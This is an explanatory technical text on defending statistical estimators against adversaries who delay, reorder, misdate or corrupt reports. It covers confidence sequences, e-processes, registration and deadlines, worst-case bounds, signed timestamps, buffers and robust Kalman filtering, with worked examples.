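In the soil survey, the result depended heavily on the choice of heuristic. Ranking the samples once and deleting the most influential ones did not reduce the flooding effect to zero even with 40 deletions, because the ranking became outdated as the posterior moved. Recalculating the ranking after every deletion reduced the effect to zero with 30. The most effective methods, which allowed fractional weights during the search and rounded them at the end, came close to zero with 20. A defender using only the single ranking would have greatly underestimated the danger. Even the best methods don't prove that 20 is the minimum.

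A defender can check a heuristic search for the worst timing by plotting the damage it finds against the attacker's budget. The true worst case never becomes milder as the budget grows, because the attacker doesn't have to use all of it. If the plotted damage falls, the search has failed to find the worst case. This happened in simulations by Carreau and colleagues, where some methods got further from the attacker's target when the budget increased beyond 40 changes, because rounding the weights spoiled the solution. The defender can also run the heuristic on a part of the log small enough to try every timing, and compare the results.

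If the adversary's budget is unknown, the defender can use the same plot to find the smallest budget that changes the decision, and then judge whether anyone could realistically delay that many reports for that long. For the 20 tests, the question is whether the laboratory could hold back four failures.

The search result also depends on the log. A decision with a wide margin last year may have a narrow one next year, so the defender should repeat the search on several logs and on simulated data that put the estimate close to the threshold. If somebody has already manipulated the log, the search starts from a biased posterior and may give a misleading budget.

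A log is least useful when the learner's beliefs determine what data it collects. For the buyer who chooses between two factories, an honest log contains the reports the buyer collected while its beliefs were accurate, but not those it would have collected after being misled. The defender therefore has to simulate the factories as well as the estimator.

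## Choosing defences and checking that they hold

A search for the worst timing shows how exposed an estimator is but does not protect it. Each defence in the table blocks only one route of attack, so most estimators need several.

| What the adversary does | Main defence | Cost | What remains possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chooses when reporting stops or when someone reads the posterior | Confidence sequence or e-process | Four to five times as many reports for the same precision | Withholding reports |
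| Delays or withholds reports because of what they say | Registration, deadlines, worst-case bounds, unpredictable reading times | A wait of one deadline, and wider bounds | Choosing which cases to test |
| Changes the order of reports | Buffer, recomputation from stored reports, or random reshuffling | The length of the buffer or batch | Withholding reports |
| Puts false dates on reports | Authenticated time-stamps and an independent clock | Usually a fraction of a second | Delaying correctly dated reports |
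| Alters values as well as timing | Robust updating | More reports for the same precision | Selecting genuine reports |
| Chooses which proofs a mathematical learner sees first | A prior that keeps a floor under each belief | Beliefs that can't become very confident before a proof arrives | Moving beliefs between the floor and the ceiling |

Modelling the reporter's motives can supplement the second row, but these defences have the advantage that they work without knowing the motives.

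### Intervals that hold at every reading time

An ordinary 95% confidence interval has a 95% chance of containing the true value at a single sample size fixed in advance. A confidence sequence is a series of intervals, one after each report, with a 95% chance that all of them contain the true value. With a confidence sequence, a company gains little by choosing when to end a drug trial, because the interval at that point still has at least a 95% chance of containing the true value.

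Howard, Ramdas and colleagues (2018), in *Time-uniform, nonparametric, nonasymptotic confidence sequences*, give a simple formula for reports with a common mean and noise whose tails are no heavier than those of a normal distribution with variance 1. After t reports with average x̄, the interval is

x̄ ± 1.7 · √((ln ln(2t) + 0.72 · ln(10.4/α)) / t)

where α is 0.05 for 95% coverage. The table compares its margin with two alternatives.

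| Reports | Ordinary 95% interval | Confidence sequence | Interval for a tenfold window |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | ±0.196 | ±0.399 | ±0.284 |
| 10,000 | ±0.0196 | ±0.042 | ±0.028 |

The confidence sequence is about twice as wide as the ordinary interval. In practice, Howard and colleagues recommend more complicated formulas, one of which stays within a factor of two of the ordinary interval's width over five orders of magnitude of sample size. The extra width ensures that a learner that declares a positive effect only when the whole interval is above zero has a false alarm rate of at most 5%, even if the trial can run indefinitely. The learner with a near-flat prior had a rate of 40% after 500 looks. The guarantee also holds when someone chooses the reading time after seeing later reports, so an insider who has seen them has no advantage.

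Much of the extra width is needed only to maintain the guarantee at sample sizes that no trial will reach. *Confidence Horizons* (Mathis and Waudby-Smith, 2026) narrows the interval by limiting the guarantee to a window from m reports to a fixed multiple of m. The last column of the table is for a tenfold window, which requires about 2.84 standard errors instead of the usual 1.96. Another version is much wider at the start of the window but needs only about 2.24 standard errors at the end, so it suits a defender who expects to decide late.

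Part of this improvement comes from a large-sample approximation that Howard and colleagues' formula does not use, so the guarantee is only approximate when m is small. The defender also has to be able to enforce the window. If an adversary can postpone the reading until after the window closes, the guarantee no longer applies.

For a quantity that changes, both methods can track the average of its values so far. However, an interval for a car's average position is of little use for locating the car now.

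### Measuring evidence as winnings

An e-process does the same for tests. It is a non-negative running score computed from the reports. If the hypothesis under test is true, the score's expected value is at most 1 at every stopping time. *Game-Theoretic Statistics and Safe Anytime-Valid Inference* (Ramdas, Grünwald and colleagues, 2022) explains it as the wealth of a gambler who starts with one unit of money and bets against the hypothesis at fair odds. In the coin example, five heads turn one unit into 16/3, the Bayes factor against fairness. If the coin is fair, the gambler has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20 units.

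For a precise hypothesis, a Bayes factor with a fixed, proper prior is an e-process. It may not be an e-process for a hypothesis such as "men and women vote alike", which doesn't specify the shared voting rate. Universal inference solves this by dividing the alternative's probability for the data by the highest probability that any shared rate gives them. The true shared rate cannot give a higher probability, so the score never exceeds that of a fair bet against the true rate. Fitting the null hypothesis to the data in this way is therefore safe, but fitting the alternative in the same way is not. The method loses some power to detect real differences.

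The person who decides when to stop may also have information that the score does not use. *Combining Evidence Across Filtrations* (Choe and Ramdas, 2024) reports a simulated test of whether days of high volatility in a stock occur at random. One of the scores in the paper uses only a summary of each day's data. Choe and Ramdas generated random sequences and stopped each at the first run of five quiet days, which cannot be identified from the summary. Over 10,000 runs, the average score at stopping was 1.39, although it should have been at most 1.

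A threshold of 20 would still be safe, because the chance that the score ever gets that high is limited. But it is unsafe to average the final score with other evidence as if the score were a fair bet. Choe and Ramdas fix this with an adjuster, a function that shrinks the highest score so far. For example, (m − 1 − ln m)/(ln m)² reduces a highest score m of 1,000 to about 21.

If a software supplier claims that a Bayesian test "handles optional stopping", a defender should ask whether the claim includes a limit on false alarms. De Heide (2021), in *Bayesian learning*, distinguishes this meaning from two others, independence of the stopping rule and calibration, which don't limit how often an adversary can succeed.

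### Registering tests and setting deadlines

Anytime-valid methods assume that every report up to the reading time has arrived, so they can't protect the buyer from a laboratory that withholds failures.

The buyer first needs to know how many tests the laboratory runs. The buyer can require the laboratory to register each test before anyone knows the result, so that it can't register only the passes. The buyer should also choose which parts to test, because registration doesn't prevent the laboratory from testing only those that look sound.

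The next step is to set a deadline for each report, measured from the date of registration. The buyer should leave out every test that has not reached its deadline, even if its result has already arrived, because including early results favours whichever kind of result arrives faster.

The laboratory tests one part a day, with passes and failures alternating, and can delay reports by up to seven days. By delaying the last four failures, it raised the buyer's estimate on day 20 to 0.611 and won the order. With a seven-day deadline, the buyer would use only the tests from the first 13 days, of which seven passed and six failed. Its estimate would be 8/15, or 0.533, and it would not order. The buyer could not use the seven newest results yet, which matters little if the pass rate is fixed but could matter a great deal if the factory has just changed its process.

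### Bounding what overdue reports could say

Some reports will miss the deadline. In the 20-test example, if ten passes and five failures have arrived, the buyer's posterior mean would be 0.500 if all five overdue tests failed. Each pass among those five adds 1/22, up to 0.727. The central 95% of the posterior runs from 0.30 to 0.70 if all five failed and from 0.53 to 0.89 if all five passed, so a cautious buyer would report a range of 0.30 to 0.89.

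If the buyer orders at a mean of 0.6 or more, the order depends on whether at least three of the five overdue tests passed. The buyer can decide once three have passed or three have failed, which may happen before all five results arrive.

The gap between the two means is k/(n + 2) when k of n reports are overdue. With 500 of 2,000 reports overdue, the gap is still 0.25, so collecting more data does not help unless a smaller share is overdue. A buyer that expects its estimate to be about 0.05 above the threshold therefore needs fewer than 5% of reports to be overdue.

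Worst-case bounds also combine well with a confidence sequence. Suppose 500 of 1,000 registered tests passed, 450 failed and 50 are overdue. The pass rate in the full sample is between 0.500 and 0.550. Pass-or-fail results vary less than the formula's standard noise, which halves the margin to 0.065, so the interval runs from 0.435 to 0.615. It is valid at every reading time and for any pattern of late reports if the registered parts are a fair sample.

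### Reading at times the reporter cannot predict

Suppose the laboratory can hold back failures for only one week in ten without being caught. If it knows when the buyer will read the posterior, it will hold them back that week. If the buyer reads on a random day, the laboratory has about a 10% chance of affecting the decision.

If the buyer picks the day of the reading at random from the next 30, a laboratory that has seen no reading by the end of day 29 knows that the reading will come on day 30. A fixed 1-in-30 chance each day avoids this, because the chance of a reading tomorrow stays the same however long the laboratory has waited, but about one time in twenty the buyer waits more than 88 days. The buyer must also keep the draw secret and stick to it, or its own staff could choose a convenient day.

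A laboratory can defeat random reading times by reporting every failure a week late, because some failures will be missing whichever day the buyer reads the results. But the buyer can detect a constant delay by checking old batches whose results are complete. A forecaster can't randomise the date of an election, but could secretly choose a cutoff date for polls at random.

### Protecting dates and order

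A digital signature reveals any later change to a report or its timestamp, and usually takes a fraction of a second to make and check. It can't show that the sensor's clock was right, so the defender also needs to compare the timestamps with a clock that the adversary doesn't control.

Secure timestamps also do not make reports arrive on time, so they hardly helped the learners that played Atari games. Sarkar and colleagues suggest that future defences may need hardware that keeps rewards and situations synchronised.

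An estimator that needs its reports in order can use a buffer that holds each report for a fixed time and releases them in timestamp order. With a half-second buffer, the newest position available for a car travelling at 20 m/s is 10 metres behind the car. A Kalman filter can predict the car's current position from the delayed reports, but with less certainty. Instead of using a buffer, an estimator can store its reports and, when one arrives late, recompute everything from that report's timestamp onwards. This takes more computing time but doesn't delay the other reports.

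Random reshuffling suits approximate estimators of fixed quantities. The defender has to wait for a complete batch before drawing the order, because an adversary who knows the order in advance can choose which report goes in which place. If a batch of 100 reports arrives at one a minute, the first report waits 99 minutes and the average report waits almost 50. If the quantity changes over time, reshuffling is suitable only if each report keeps its original timestamp and the estimator uses it.

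Independent sources need not add delay if the estimator processes them in parallel. But requiring all of them to agree is dangerous, because one slow source can block the decision. Taking the median of three sources is better, because once two have reported, the median must lie between their values, whatever the third does.

### Giving less weight to surprising reports

Robust updating was designed for reports with bad values, caused for example by sensor faults or data-entry errors. One approach, generalised Bayes, replaces the log-likelihood in Bayes' rule with another measure of how well each value of the unknown quantity fits the report.

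Duran-Martin, Altamirano and colleagues (2024), in *Outlier-robust Kalman Filtering through Generalised Bayes*, use this approach to limit the effect of a surprising measurement. Let e be the innovation, in standard deviations of the measurement noise. Their filter multiplies the log-likelihood by

w = 1 / (1 + e²/c²)

where c is a number the designer chooses. This has the same effect as dividing the noise variance R by w in the update step, so the filter treats a surprising reading as a very noisy one.

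The next table applies this to a filter whose ordinary gain is 0.1, with c set to 3.

| Innovation | Ordinary filter moves by | Weighted filter moves by |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.09 |
| 3 | 0.3 | 0.16 |
| 10 | 1 | 0.09 |
| 100 | 10 | 0.01 |

No single reading can move the weighted filter's estimate by more than about 0.16. Duran-Martin and colleagues prove that a corrupted measurement can have only a limited effect on their filter's posterior, but an unlimited effect on an ordinary Kalman filter's. In their simulations of a moving object, the weighted filter took no longer to run than the ordinary one, while two earlier robust filters took 1.2 to 5.3 times as long. It also tracked the object well when 5% of the measurements were centred on twice the true position.

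The paper sets c by minimising the error in the first trial, which requires knowing the object's true path, so a defender would need to tune c on simulated data or on past data with a trusted reference. The paper also lists limitations, including that the filter assumes known noise variances and is not robust to sudden jumps in the quantity being estimated.

For tests, *Huber-robust likelihood ratio tests for composite nulls and alternatives* (Saha and Ramdas, 2024) shows how to limit how much each report can change an e-process. The defender first sets ε, the share of reports that an adversary might corrupt. Suppose a buyer tests whether a factory's pass rate is 30% or 70%. A pass normally multiplies the evidence for 70% by 7/3, or 2.33. If ε is 10%, the multiplier falls to 1.70. When the true rate is 70% and every report is honest, the evidence then takes about 14 reports to reach 20, instead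 of about nine.

*Huber-Robust Confidence Sequences* (Wang and Ramdas, 2023) provides intervals for a mean with the same kind of protection. These intervals cannot shrink to zero width, because an adversary who controls a fixed share of the data can cause a bias that more data won't remove.

### Why outlier protection misses good timing

A filter that discounts extreme values does little against an adversary who selects ordinary ones. Suppose a sensor's readings have a true mean of zero and normal noise with a standard deviation of 1, and an adversary withholds every negative reading. An ordinary average settles at 0.80. The weighted filter with c = 3 settles at 0.78 if it assumes the quantity is fixed. The readings that get through are all genuine and mostly small, so the filter barely discounts them. With pass-or-fail results, no individual value can look extreme.

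The method of Saha and Ramdas works better because it doesn't depend on what the corrupted reports look like. It allows the probability of any event to differ by up to ε from what an honest stream would give. If an adversary withholds a share ε of independent reports, the probabilities for the delivered reports change by at most ε, so the method also covers withholding.

The allowance, ε, applies to each report given the earlier ones, so an adversary who withholds few reports overall can still exceed it by concentrating them just before a decision. ε must also be less than half of the largest difference between the probabilities that the two hypotheses assign to the same event. For pass rates of 30% and 70%, that difference is 0.4, so ε must be below 0.2. A laboratory that withholds five results in 20 exceeds this limit, and no choice of ε then gives the buyer a useful test of those two rates.

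### When one defence weakens another

Adding robust weights can make an estimator depend on the order of its data when it did not before. Suppose a filter estimates a fixed quantity from five readings of 4 and five of −4, starting from a prior with mean 0 and standard deviation 10. The ordinary filter ends at 0 in either order. The weighted filter with c = 3 ends at 2.9 if the readings of 4 come first and at −2.9 if they come last, because the first group makes the second look like errors. An adversary can exploit this by delaying unfavourable reports until the filter is confident enough to discount them.

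Blocking the stream can cause a similar problem. Duran-Martin and colleagues also describe a version of the filter that ignores any reading too far from the prediction. The cutoff depends only on the measurement noise, not on how uncertain the prediction has become. Suppose the quantity typically moves by one noise standard deviation per step and the filter ignores readings more than three noise standard deviations from the prediction. If an adversary blocks the readings for 25 steps, the filter will ignore the next genuine one more than half of the time. It may then keep ignoring genuine readings until the quantity happens to drift back towards the prediction. Basing the cutoff on the combined variance of the prediction and the noise would prevent this, but the filter would then accept larger errors after a gap.

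A buffer that relies on false time-stamps can do even more harm. For example, a buffer might release each report once it has seen a stamp five seconds newer, and discard any report that arrives with a stamp more than five seconds older than the newest one seen. If a compromised sensor sends one reading stamped 60 seconds in the future, the buffer will discard every honest sensor's readings for the next 55 seconds. Secure sensor fusion can't repair this, because it needs the honest readings. Li and colleagues place a buffer in front of their secure filter and acknowledge that false stamps may mislead it. A defender can time the buffer by its own clock, reject stamps from the future, and give each sensor a separate queue.

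If the buyer relies on worst-case bounds, a laboratory that wants to prevent any decision could register thousands of tests and never report them, which would make the bounds too wide to be useful. The buyer can stop this by deciding how many tests there will be.

### Applying and retesting the defences

The order of installation matters because each defence relies on the data that reach it:

1. Settle which reports should exist. Select the cases, register them and set a deadline for each.
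2. Protect the reports at their source with signatures and an independent clock.
3. Restore the order, using a buffer that runs on the defender's own clock or by recomputing from stored reports.
4. Put bounds on whatever is overdue.
5. Choose the update rule. Use exact updating where possible, and add robust weights only if false values are a realistic threat.
6. Choose how to read the result, with an anytime-valid method and an unpredictable reading time if the decision allows one.

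A defender who started with the last step would have a valid interval for a biased stream.

After each step, the defender should rerun the search for the worst timing on the whole system, from the arrival of raw reports to the decision. Testing the buffer and the filter separately would miss the 55 seconds of discarded readings. The defender should also repeat the shuffle test after any change to the update rule, since robust weights can make the result depend on the order of the readings. The whole system needs another full test after later changes to the software, sources, deadlines or decision threshold.

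Each retest should include an adversary with the opposite goal. In the 20-test example, a laboratory could win an undeserved order by withholding four failures. If the buyer registers the tests and orders only when the lower bound on the mean is at least 0.6, withholding failures no longer helps. But suppose a better factory passes 15 of its 20 tests and deserves the order. A rival trying to block it would have to withhold eight passes from the naive buyer but only three from the protected buyer, because the lower bound counts each missing pass as a failure. A buyer who would lose more by missing a good factory than by using a bad one might prefer to wait for the overdue results instead of refusing the order.
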